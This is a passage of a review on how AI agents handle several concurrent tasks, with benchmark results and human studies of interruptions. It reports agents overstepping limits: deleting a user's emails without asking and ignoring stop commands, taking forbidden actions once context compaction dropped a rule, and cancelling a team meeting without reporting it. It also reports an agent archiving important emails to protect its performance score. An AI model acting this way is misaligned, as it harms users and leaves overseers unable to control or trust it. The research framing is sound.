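Where the rule is written also matters. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when a user had given the rule in conversation, but did no harm when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses preserve. An owner who hands over new jobs during the day will probably give most rules in conversation.

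Chen chose harsh compaction settings, so the 30% figure may be high for ordinary use. In a test of different summary lengths, 88% of rules survived with a 300-word limit and 23% with a 15-word limit.

### What the missing rule does

Ying and colleagues examined the cause more closely by controlling what the summary contained. In one of their simulated tasks, an operator asks an agent to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a failed program, but not to change the live system. If a preliminary check fails, the agent must wait for the person in charge of the release. The check fails, and a tool for making the change directly becomes available.

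They compared three versions of four such tasks, with five models and 100 runs per version:

- With the full context, the agents never broke the rule.
- With a summary that kept the rule, they never broke it either.
- With a summary that left the rule out, they broke it in 87% of runs.

Agents were just as safe with a summary that kept the rule as with the full record, so the failures came from omitting the rule, not from compaction itself. In the example, the agent with the incomplete summary still had the task of getting the program working again and a direct way to do it, which it took. When the summary included the rule, an agent using the same model requested authorisation.

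Ying and colleagues removed the rule on purpose, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. They also chose the four of ten tasks with the most violations, and the rate over all ten was 62%. Without the rule, the rate still varied by model. Over those ten tasks, Tencent's hy4-preview took the forbidden action in 30% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 92%. A cautious model may ask before a drastic step even if nobody has told it to.

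Agents also sometimes break a rule that is still in their context. In a separate experiment with six other tasks, agents broke a fully visible rule in 9.3% of 300 runs when they had a tool that let them do so.

Ying and colleagues suggest that summaries lose prohibitions because they normally record what the agent has achieved and what comes next. For example, a summary might include "sorted 1,900 of 3,000 messages" but omit "delete nothing without asking", which doesn't describe any progress. A summary can therefore read well even when it lacks the instruction the agent needs most.

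### How many rules survive repeated summaries

An agent that works all day may go through several compactions. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly compacted 20 real sets of instructions that developers had written for AI agents, halving the text each time. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt behind Claude Code's compaction command, which included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% did.

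If each round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have been left after five rounds. Rules that survived the first round were therefore more likely to survive later ones, with about 66% kept per round on average. Halving the text five times leaves about 3% of it, so the summaries did favour rules over other material, but not nearly enough to keep most of them.

These figures give a rough estimate of how extra jobs could affect the deletion rule. Suppose the agent would go through one compaction with the mailbox job alone, and three if the oak negotiation and the Milan trip were also filling its context. The chance that the rule survives would fall from 53% to about 23%.

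Real sessions may lose rules more slowly, because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any text over the limit before scoring and compacted instruction files rather than records of live work. But their automatic scoring can also understate the loss, since it is based on key words and can miss a lost qualification. In a sample that covered several compaction methods, human raters judged 28% of the rules scored as preserved to be weaker than the originals. Violations also rose with repetition in Chen's study, from 0% to 78% over four compactions.

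### An email agent that stopped asking

In February 2026, a case much like the workshop's mailbox made the news. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent to an email account and told it to ask before acting. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent running on the user's own computer. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but in the real one it began deleting messages without asking, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

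Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the original instruction. Sources differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman reported that it was the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails. Willison (2026), a software developer, described in a blog post a screenshot of a command to trash everything older than 15 February except the messages on the agent's list to keep.

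Yue attributed the failure to compaction, but that may not fully explain it. The agent also carried on after repeated commands to stop, which losing an instruction from hours earlier doesn't explain. Yue had tried to remove all the standing instructions to be proactive, but wasn't sure of having found every one. Because the agent had only one job, the incident is evidence that agents can lose a rule during long work, but not that working on several tasks at once makes them lose it.

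### A rule half applied in Click

*Switch-SWE* is the only experiment here that compares the same requirements with and without unfinished tasks in between. In one session, an agent had to fix how flags work in Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. Flags are options that a user can switch on. Some are yes-or-no settings, and others stand for a particular value. If the default is "True", Click should use the flag's value for a value flag but keep "True" for a yes-or-no flag. A later request extended this rule to defaults that a function computes while the program runs.

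When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running in OpenCode, worked without interruption, it used the same check for fixed and computed defaults and passed every test. In the interrupted session, it returned from other tasks and added the check only for computed defaults, so a yes-or-no flag with a fixed default of "True" could still turn into "False". The agent found nothing wrong when it checked its own work. It passed all 732 tests of existing behaviour but failed four of the seven tests of the new behaviour.

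Chang and colleagues present this as a case of losing track of an earlier requirement, but their account shows that the agent had wrongly treated the first request as done before the interruption, so the other tasks can't have caused the original mistake. Those tasks may have kept the agent from noticing the mistake when it returned, but the two sessions had already diverged by then, and one pair of runs isn't enough to separate the effect of the interruptions from chance. In another task, the same agent came back several times, kept all the earlier requirements and passed every test.

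Compaction was on, and the trace doesn't show whether the first request was still in the context. The forgotten rule was also a requirement for the software, not a limit on the agent's actions, so forgetting it led to a faulty program rather than an unauthorised action.

### Would one long job do the same damage?

Most of this forgetting would probably happen in a single job with as much text, so it doesn't count as a concurrency effect.

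Working on several tasks at once could still make agents forget more constraints than a long history alone does. Users often don't repeat a task's rules when an agent resumes it, and SCARBench shows that this omission matters when the history is long. Running SCARBench once with neutral filler and once with open tasks would show whether the open tasks do extra harm. The studies of compaction all tested one line of work at a time, so they can't show whether a summary drops the mailbox rule more often when it must also cover the oak negotiation and the Milan trip.

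## Do agents choose the wrong task or act at the wrong time?

Agents often fail to start tasks that are waiting for them, and they miss many actions they are supposed to take later. When five agents each had 20 tasks on one shared machine, they scored 13.0 to 22.7 points lower than on the same tasks alone, mostly because they never started or never finished some of them. There is much less evidence about whether agents put the most urgent task first.

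The furniture workshop's agent could make any of these priority mistakes:

- **Intake (which tasks to start):** The agent spends the whole morning on the mailbox and never sends the oak supplier a first offer.
- **Order (which open task to work on now):** The agent has started all three jobs and knows that the airline's hold ends at noon, but it carries on sorting newsletters.
- **Timing (when a postponed action falls due):** The owner tells the agent to buy the ticket once the client confirms the meeting. The client confirms at 11:15, and the agent doesn't notice that the moment has come.

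Operating systems use admission control to limit how many programs run at once and a priority queue to choose which one runs next (*HiveMind*, 2026). The *HiveMind* system applies both tools to groups of agents. An agent with several jobs usually has to decide for itself how many to work on at once and which to do next.

### Twenty tasks on one machine

Zhu and colleagues tested how an agent takes on new tasks by releasing them while it was already working. Most of the tasks were command-line jobs, such as building a program or processing data. A medium workload had 10 tasks arriving over 20 minutes and a 150-minute time limit. A heavy workload had 20 tasks arriving over an hour and a 240-minute limit.

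The agent could look at every task released so far and claimed a task when it decided to work on it. When the run ended, separate programs checked the results, sometimes giving partial credit. For comparison, each agent also did the same tasks one at a time, with the whole machine to itself.

| Model and harness | Medium, alone | Medium, shared | Loss | Heavy, alone | Heavy, shared | Loss | Heavy tasks never claimed |
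|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.5 | 79.7 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 13.0 | 0% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 74.3 | 68.1 | 6.3 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 19.3 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 85.3 | 70.9 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.1 | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 74.9 | 53.9 | 21.1 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 79.5 | 54.4 | 25.1 | 58.1 | 35.4 | 22.7 | 48% |

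Agents' scores on tasks given one at a time predicted their scores on a medium workload poorly. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on single tasks, but Kimi K3 scored 14 points higher when the tasks arrived together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than both on single tasks, but its score fell the most when the tasks arrived together.

A scoring flaw makes the medium losses somewhat too large. Three tasks write their answers to the same file, and half of the medium workloads include two of these tasks. The file can hold only one answer at the end, so one of the two tasks always fails. Every agent lost at least 3.9 to 6.4 points this way, which is more than Claude Opus 5's entire loss.

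Sharing the machine also helped all five agents produce more successful work per minute than they did when they worked through the tasks one by one. They produced between 1.04 times as much (GPT-5.6 Sol on heavy workloads) and 2.46 times as much (GLM-5.3 on heavy workloads). A user who cares about speed might therefore accept some failed tasks.

### Missing work, not wrong work

On heavy workloads, agents lost most of their points on tasks they never claimed, tasks they hadn't finished at the time limit, and tasks they finished only after using too much memory. These tasks accounted for 7.3 of the 13.0 points that Claude Opus 5 lost. Each of the other agents lost between 16.4 and 25.6 points on them. For three of those agents, this was more than their total loss, because they did better on some of their other tasks than when they did each one by itself. Tasks that an agent completed normally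 never lowered its score by more than 1.3 points overall. This suggests that the agents' main problem wasn't confusion, which would have led to a lot of finished but faulty work.

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost so much because they often worked on one task at a time. GLM-5.3 would have needed about 720 minutes to do a heavy workload's tasks in sequence, but it had only 240. It claimed all 20 tasks in 9 of its 15 heavy runs. In the other 6, it claimed between 5 and 10 tasks and never had more than two open at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never had more than three open at once in any run, while Claude Opus 5 had at least six open at once in every run.

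The agents in these slow runs were busy. In each of its six slow runs, GLM-5.3 issued 145 to 281 commands but used the tool for taking on tasks only 12 to 17 times. It put a lot of effort into a few tasks and left the rest waiting. This behavior varied between runs, and GLM-5.3 claimed 20, 8 and 8 tasks in three runs of the same workload.

Memory was the other main limit. Kimi K3 used more than the permitted 8 GiB in 6 of its 15 heavy runs, and anything it finished after that point scored zero. The machine didn't enforce the limit, so some of this work may have been correct. Processing power was not a limit. In the detailed tests of GLM-5.3, typical use of the four processor cores stayed below 30% while tasks were waiting.

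Agents can also start too much at once. When Zhu and colleagues released all 20 tasks to GLM-5.3 at the beginning, the model claimed them sooner but exceeded the memory limit in 7 of 15 runs instead of 2, and its score fell from 44.4 to 29.9. *PeakBench* (2026) describes a similar mistake with individual tool calls, where agents launch every call that can run in parallel without accounting for the machine's capacity.

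Scheduling and resource limits explain more of the loss than interference between tasks does, though they may not explain all of it. Unclaimed tasks are better evidence for this than unfinished ones, which an agent might have left because other tasks distracted it. The agent never worked on the unclaimed tasks, so it can't have mixed them up with others. But a crowded context might still have made it stop claiming tasks. In two of GLM-5.3's six slow runs, the agent mentioned compaction in its final message, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

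GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception on medium workloads. About half of its 14.5-point loss came from tasks that it completed, and its runs ended after 64 minutes on average, well before the limit, so lack of time doesn't explain why its work was worse. Interference might explain it, but the agent may instead have hurried because of its instructions. In the shared runs, it was told to "complete as many tasks as possible, as fast as possible", while in the solo runs it got only the task itself.

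### A limit of two tasks

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of running GLM-5.3 to measure the effect of the agent's own management. In two, a simple program handed out tasks in order of arrival and kept one or two open at a time. In the other two, the agent made these decisions itself, with or without written advice on managing tasks and resources.

| Who decides | Medium score | Medium tasks claimed | Heavy score | Heavy tasks claimed |
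|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, one task at a time | 39.5 | 52% | 28.6 | 30% |
| Program, two tasks at a time | 56.6 | 80% | 42.8 | 54% |
| Agent, no advice | 53.9 | 76% | 44.4 | 76% |
| Agent, with advice | 60.2 | 81% | 39.2 | 86% |

Going from one task at a time to two improved the score by 17 points on medium workloads and 14 on heavy ones. The fixed limit of two came within four points of the best result on both, although it didn't involve judging which tasks were large or small. Taking on more tasks didn't reliably help. With advice, the agent claimed more heavy tasks than under any other arrangement but scored lower than without advice.

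On heavy workloads, giving the one-at-a-time program ten hours instead of four closed only about a quarter of the gap between its score and the score the agent got by managing the tasks itself. That would put the program's score at about 33. Ten hours should have been enough to do more than half of the tasks in sequence, so slowness can't be the only reason the program did badly.

Zhu and colleagues tested the fixed limit only on GLM-5.3, and the best limit probably depends on the machine and the model. In a separate workload of 30 tasks, run three times, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74 of the 90 attempts and never had more than two tasks open at once. A fast agent can evidently get through a long list with little overlap between tasks.

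None of this shows whether agents work on tasks in a sensible order, because the tasks had no deadlines and counted equally, and the agent had to take them in the order they arrived.

### A simulated week of things to do later

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do an intended task at the right later moment while busy with something else. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of this ability for agents. The test simulates a week in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities to move the day along, and decides whether to take any action from a menu. The menu includes actions that are due now, due later, or never due.

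At one breakfast, for example, the agent's options include taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form and picking up a hold. Only the antibiotic is due. The form becomes due when it appears on a website, and the agent won't know that it has unless it checks the site.

The week contains 83 intentions, 81 of which count towards the score. Forty-two of the 83 fall due when something happens in the scene, 26 at a particular time, and 15 when news arrives through a channel such as email or a parcel tracker. The agent sees the clock and the other channels only when it checks them. Later messages cancel or reschedule some of the intentions.

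The score, called set-F1, penalises both missed actions and unwanted ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of due actions the agent took, FP (false positives) is the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due actions it missed.

Suppose three of the workshop agent's eight possible actions are due at noon: paying for the seat, answering the supplier and sending the client an arrival time.

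- If the agent takes two of these actions and nothing else, its score is 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 80%.
- If it takes one of them and one action that isn't due, its score is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 40%.
- If it takes all eight actions to be safe, it misses nothing but scores only 6 / (6 + 5 + 0) = 55%.

Liu and Gabriel add up the three counts over the whole week before they calculate the score.

The eight models averaged 60.0% without any aids. They averaged 65.1% in the best of the eight arrangements, which let an agent switch on regular reminders to check the channels. The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but its results table lists 65.1% as the average over all eight models and 79.1% as GPT-5.4's score in that arrangement.

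Judging by the counts behind the 60.0% average, a typical agent took about 45 of the 81 actions at the right step and missed about 36. It also took about 25 actions that weren't due. Attempts to reduce the misses tended to produce more unwanted actions. With automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes, agents took 60% of the clock-based actions on time, up from 46%. But unwanted actions over the eight runs rose from 199 to 489, and the average score fell to 57.8%.

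The agents rarely checked for new information. Without aids, they looked at the clock or another channel about 13 times in the week, although 41 of the 83 intentions depended on information they had to look up. They took none of the actions that depended on an email, a bank balance or a parcel. If the workshop's client confirms the Milan meeting by email, an agent like this would probably miss it unless something else prompted it to look.

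PM-Bench doesn't show how much the ongoing activity contributes to these failures. No version lets the agent wait for its cues with nothing else to do, and the everyday activities are easy choices, unlike negotiating a price. Each model also went through only one simulated week, once per arrangement, so small differences between models mean little.

### Reminders that come too rarely or too often

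Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of a second task. In each of 488 scenarios, a user mentions something in passing, such as having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi. The conversation moves on to other matters. Later the user writes something like "I've arrived", and the model should bring up the cello even though nobody asked for a reminder. The scenarios come in up to three versions, which makes 1,265 tasks in total:

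- **Clean:** the user's last message is only the trigger, such as the news of having arrived.
- **Overloaded:** the last message has the same words, followed by an unrelated request.
- **Negative:** the problem has been solved in the meantime, so the model should say nothing about it.

The table shows how often the models responded correctly.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
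| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |

Adding a competing request made every model less likely to give the reminder. The rest of the conversation stayed the same and the request added little text, so length can't explain much of the drop. This is good evidence that handling one task can make a model miss another. However, the request arrived in the same message as the trigger for the reminder, and the model only had to write a reply, so the result may not apply to an agent partway through a long job.

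More reasoning nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.2, but it still gave an unnecessary reminder in 56% of the negative scenarios. GPT-4o gave far fewer unnecessary reminders and missed most of the necessary ones when it had another request to deal with. The high score that GPT-5.2 achieved on the clean scenarios may therefore come partly from a habit of mentioning any earlier risk, whether or not it still exists. (Negative versions exist for only three of the five types of scenario, so the columns don't cover quite the same situations.)

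When a model misses a reminder, it usually still seems able to recall the earlier fact. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about that fact, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. At that length, it gave the reminder unprompted less than 40% of the time. Zhu and Yuan similarly found that models could restate rules they weren't following.

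In scenarios about where things are or what state they are in, GPT-4.1 gave reminders much more often when the user had asked for a warning than when the user had only mentioned the relevant fact. Asking for a warning raised its reminder rate from 57% to 100% when there was no competing request, and from 25% to 60% when there was one. The workshop's agent is therefore more likely to act on "book the seat before noon" than on a passing remark that the airline is holding a seat.

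### Urgency, harm and competing principals

An unnecessary reminder about a cello is a minor annoyance, but an unnecessary purchase of a non-refundable ticket could cost the workshop hundreds of euros. Set-F1 counts each as one unwanted action. To prioritize well, the workshop's agent would have to consider how soon each task is due and how much harm a mistake would do. If the firm's bookkeeper also gave it tasks, it would have to decide whose request comes first. No test described here makes an agent weigh all three factors together, but several cover one or two.

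In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), agents assign 200 computing jobs to processors, and 60% of the jobs are time-critical. Each job comes with a deadline and a class, so the agents don't have to work out which jobs are urgent. They also don't carry out the jobs, so they never have to break off half-finished work.

An email test in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) requires more judgement. An agent sorts the inbox of a product manager, who wants to see all messages from customers and have anything time-sensitive flagged. The agent's instructions also say that messages about billing complaints will count against its performance score. In a published example, the agent archived all four important messages about billing complaints, which it should have forwarded or marked as urgent. It may have put the score ahead of the manager's wishes. However, the example covers only one inbox, and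 the conflict is between a user's wishes and a score rather than between two jobs.

*ClashBench* tests whether agents harm other work when a new task needs something that an existing task is using. In one case, an agent has to book a room for a client meeting of eight people, but a weekly team meeting occupies the only suitable one. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled the team meeting, booked the room and reported only that the client meeting was arranged. Across 17 models and 268 such conflicts, agents completed the new task and left the existing one broken in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

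These agents evidently prioritized their assigned task over one they merely came across. But they had no information about which was more urgent and often could not do both, so the right response was usually to explain the conflict and let the user choose. The test therefore measures whether an agent leaves a decision to the user, not how well it would make the decision if the user had delegated it.

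For competing principals, the closest test is the one in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, where a model has to choose which of several people's requests to accept and seniority settles any conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9% on this choice, and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1%. The paper describes the general problem as choosing the action that maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N

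Here U_i measures how well the action serves person i, and w_i is the weight that person's interests should get. In the experiments, the researchers fixed the weights in advance and left weights that depend on the task to future work. The workshop's agent would need weights that depend on the task. The owner outranks the bookkeeper, but that doesn't mean the owner's newsletters should come before a tax payment the bookkeeper needs to make today.

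A researcher could extend the noon-or-midnight test of the airline's hold by giving the agent jobs from both people and changing one other detail at a time. Missing the seat could cost €300 instead of €30, or the bookkeeper could be the one who needed the flight. An agent with sensible priorities would respond to the higher cost, but it would respond to the change of traveller only if it mattered who was travelling. The test would also have to score the consequences of the agent's choices. If it only counted completed tasks, an agent that cleared the mailbox and lost a €300 seat would score as well as one that booked the seat and left the newsletters until the afternoon.

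## What errors do people make when they juggle tasks?

People respond more slowly just after they switch tasks, and after an interruption they are more likely to repeat or skip a step. In one laboratory experiment, interruptions of about four seconds tripled these mistakes. In hospitals, observational studies link interruptions to errors in giving medicines, but three experiments found no effect on the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses. A randomised trial of "do not interrupt" vests found that they reduced neither interruptions nor medication errors.

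### The cost of switching

In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters such as "G7". One task was to decide whether the digit was odd or even, and the other was to decide whether the letter was a consonant or a vowel. In five of the six experiments, people did each task twice in a row before switching to the other, so they always knew which one came next.

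The switch cost is the extra time people need when the task has just changed:

switch cost = (average response time after a switch) − (average response time after a repeat)

If people took 900 milliseconds after a switch and 700 after a repeat, the switch cost would be 200 milliseconds.

When people do each task twice in a row before switching, they keep both tasks in mind throughout, so the difference in performance between the first and second turns comes from the switch. A simpler experiment would compare a list that uses only one task with a list that alternates between two, but this would mix the effect of switching with the effect of keeping two tasks in mind.

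The slowdown after a switch shrank as the pause before each pair grew to 0.6 seconds, but a large slowdown remained even with a pause of 1.2 seconds. Only the first response after a switch was affected. Rogers and Monsell suggest that people can partly prepare for a new task, but finish switching only when they see an item to apply it to. Seeing a character also seems to remind people of the task it belongs to. Responses were slower, and the slowdown after a switch was larger, when the pair included a character from the other task, like the 7 in "G7" when the question is about the letter.

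People usually make more errors right after switching tasks, according to Monsell's 2003 review, *Task switching*. *Task switching* attributes this drop in performance partly to the time needed to set up the new task and partly to effects that carry over from the old one.

Some of the apparent switch cost comes from reading a new cue. In many experiments, a cue on the screen announces each task and changes whenever the task does. When researchers gave each task two cues, a new cue for the same task slowed people down almost as much as a new task did, so most of the delay in those experiments came from reading the new cue. This explanation is weaker for experiments where the tasks follow a fixed order that people know in advance.

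Every trial in these experiments is self-contained, so people never have to remember where they left off, unlike someone returning to a half-finished job.

### How a suspended goal fades

Older theories often treated a person's goals like a stack of papers, where finishing the top one always uncovers the one beneath. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people store goals in the same way as other memories, so they can forget or confuse them. In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. The activation m is

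m = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has recalled the goal, and T is the time since they formed it. Activation therefore rises each time they recall the goal and falls as the goal ages. If the goal's age quadruples and the person hasn't recalled it again, n/√T halves.

Suppose a nurse has spent 100 seconds preparing a medicine and has called that goal to mind 20 times, so n/√T is 2. Then the phone rings. After 25 seconds of conversation, the nurse has thought about the caller's request 15 times, so its value is 3, and the medicine's value has fallen to 1.8. When the call ends, the request is still the more active goal. Activation also fluctuates at random in the model, so the nurse sometimes acts on the less active goal.

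A cue can bring the older goal back to mind. A half-filled syringe may remind the nurse of the medicine, but only if the nurse connected the two before turning to the phone. The nurse can therefore use the seconds between the first ring and picking up to note what comes next. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Sloane, Donkin and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory evidence that even two seconds' warning can help people resume a multi-stage problem and make fewer errors.

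Concentrating on a goal for longer isn't always better, because a goal that is stronger in memory interferes more with the goals that follow it. Altmann and Trafton used a model to estimate how long people should spend fixing each goal in memory in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a pile of disks between pegs and have to set aside one goal to achieve another. New goals came up about every seven seconds, and the estimate was one to two seconds per goal. People took about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that required planning. This is consistent with the model, but it is a loose test because the 2.4 seconds also include working out the next goal.

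### A few seconds are enough

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a task with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL, in that order. At each step, the students chose between two answers about a letter and a digit on the screen. At step U, for example, they reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at step N, whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it. After L, they started again at U. The screen didn't show which step came next, so they had to remember their place.

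About every six steps, the task disappeared and the students had to type two or four characters. When the task returned, they had to carry on from where they had stopped. Each student had 40 interruptions in about half an hour. Each step had its own two response keys, so the researchers could tell whether a student had done the wrong step or given a wrong answer at the right step.

| | Interruptions of 4.4 seconds | Interruptions of 2.8 seconds |
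|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, straight after an interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step, on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions roughly tripled mistakes in the order of steps, and the shorter ones doubled them. The effect lasted only one step. When the students were at the right step, they gave no more wrong answers than usual, so the interruptions hadn't made them careless in general. They evidently resumed in the wrong place without much hesitation, since the next step took them 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions and no longer than usual after the shorter ones.

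Fading memory can't fully explain these errors, because the 2.8-second interruptions took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step normally brings the next one to mind, and that an interruption breaks this link.

During uninterrupted work, students were more likely to skip a step than to repeat the one they had just done, but after the longer interruptions, repeating was more common. A nurse who makes these mistakes could miss a dose or give it twice.

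The rate of mistakes tripled after an interruption, but this added few mistakes. With 40 interruptions, a rate of 5.8% is about 2.3 mistakes per student, compared with 0.7 at the normal rate. Nearly two thirds of all mistakes in the order of steps happened during uninterrupted work, because most steps didn't follow an interruption.

Many earlier experiments found that interruptions made people slower to resume but no less accurate. Altmann and colleagues think the richer displays in those experiments may have let people work out where they had left off, though this would have taken some time. An interruption can even reduce errors, for example by giving people a break from a monotonous task.

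### Similar, relevant and difficult interruptions

Altmann and colleagues used the four-character interruptions to test whether an interruption does more harm when it resembles the main task, as it should if people confuse one task with another. One group typed letters that were also answer keys in the main task, and the other typed digits. The two groups made about the same number of ordering mistakes afterwards.

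This is only a narrow test of similarity, since both groups were copying characters. The similar interruptions, typing letters, were also shorter than typing digits (4.0 seconds on average versus 4.8), which may have hidden some of the extra harm.

An interruption can also resemble the current task without being relevant to it. An email about the report someone is writing may contain information they need, but an email about a different report could resemble their work just as closely and not help. Studies of office software have found that notifications relevant to the current task disrupt it less than unrelated ones.

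The difficulty of an interruption does seem to matter. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving the Tower of London, another puzzle that involves planning a series of moves. People took longer to resume their goal after a more complex interruption, and also after a longer one. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts the effect of length. The effect of complexity suggests that time away from the goal is not the only factor.

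### Things to do later

Interrupted people need to remember where they were, while people who postpone an action rely on prospective memory. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of cue that can prompt it:

- **An event:** A nurse plans to give a patient a tablet with lunch. The arrival of the lunch tray can bring the tablet to mind.
- **A time:** The nurse plans to give the tablet at two o'clock. Nothing on the ward changes at two, so the nurse has to keep checking the time or set an alarm.

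An event only works as a reminder if the person notices it and connects it with what they intended to do. If a colleague brings the lunch while the nurse is with another patient, the nurse misses the cue.

In the classic laboratory test of remembering a future action, people work on a demanding task, such as memorising words, and have to press a key whenever a particular word appears. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, extended the earlier account of suspended goals to this test and fitted it to data from a 1990 experiment. Their model treats remembering a future action as similar to resuming an interrupted one. Fitting one existing set of results supports the model less strongly than predicting new ones would.

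Some steps are easy to forget even without a delay. Someone who copies a document may take the copies and leave the original in the machine. Psychologists call this a post-completion error, because the forgotten step comes after the person has achieved the main goal. Altmann and colleagues note that such steps have unusually high error rates in laboratory tasks.

The account of goals as memories offers a plausible explanation. While the copies are printing, the person remembers the whole procedure because they still have the goal of getting the copies. Once the copies are ready, the next goal is probably to take them to a meeting, and nothing about the copies reminds the person of the original. A nurse who has given a medicine but hasn't yet recorded it is in a similar position. If someone then asks for help, the nurse may forget to record the dose, and a colleague may give it again.

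Pilots face both problems. Suppose a crew postpones a checklist item until the aircraft has left a slushy taxiway. Finishing the previous item would normally remind them to do it, but by the time the postponed item is due, that cue has passed and they have moved on to something else.

### Interruptions at work

Emergency physicians are interrupted 9.7 times an hour on average and primary-care physicians 3.9 times, according to figures cited in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022). Counts range across studies from less than one an hour to 20.

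Several observational studies have found more errors where there are more interruptions:

- A 2010 study by Westbrook and colleagues, cited by Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, linked interruptions of nurses to more frequent and more severe errors in giving medicines.
- Sloane and colleagues cite a study in which radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) were 12% more likely to have made a diagnostic error in a report when someone had interrupted them.
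- Sloane and colleagues also cite research in which people never returned to the original task after 13% to 18% of interruptions.

Interruptions are correlated with errors, but that doesn't prove they cause them. A busy shift may bring more phone calls, sicker patients and less time for each, any of which could lead to errors. Doctors may also leave some tasks unfinished on purpose because a more urgent one has come up or a colleague has taken over.

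Direct evidence is scarce even where interruptions are most frequent. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of emergency departments. It found that interruptions were linked with workload, stress and disrupted work, but only one study had measured task errors directly, and there was no proof that interruptions harmed patients. Some interruptions were useful because they passed on information about a patient. A nurse might, for example, stop a doctor to report that a patient is getting worse, so it would be a mistake to count every interruption as a hazard.

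Aviation has gone further in preventing interruptions. After several errors that involved distractions and oversights, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule in 1981 to keep interruptions out of critical moments such as take-off and landing. Sloane and colleagues describe the rule as very successful but give no figures for how far errors fell. Hospitals have copied the idea with areas where staff may not interrupt a nurse preparing medicines. In one intensive care unit, this reduced interruptions by 40.9%, though fewer interruptions don't guarantee fewer errors.

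### The trial of "do not interrupt" vests

Berdot and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 29 units of four French hospitals. In 14 units, nurses wore a blue vest with a message asking people not to interrupt them while they prepared medication, and posters explained the vest to patients and visitors. The other 15 units carried on as usual. Trained observers followed nurses on their rounds. Pharmacists then compared what the observers had seen with the prescriptions, without knowing which group each unit was in.

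The table shows the share of doses with at least one error and with at least one interruption.

| | Vest units, before | Vest units, during | Other units, before | Other units, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error | 4.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Doses with an interruption | 13.4% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 20.8% |

The vests had no detectable effect on either measure, although nurses wore them for 90% of the doses observed. This is strong evidence against the vests, but because they didn't reduce interruptions, the trial can't show whether fewer interruptions would have led to fewer errors.

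During the main part of the trial, 76 of the 1,099 interrupted doses contained an error (6.9%), compared with 322 of the 4,927 uninterrupted ones (6.5%). Berdot and colleagues likewise found no significant association between interruptions and errors. This comparison is also observational, but it was made in the same setting where earlier research had found a link.

Berdot and colleagues didn't count doses given at the wrong time, because these are hard to observe and usually matter less to the patient. But interruptions might well cause such errors, and the trial would have counted a tablet given an hour late as correct. They also designed the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, a figure taken from a study of barcode scanning, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

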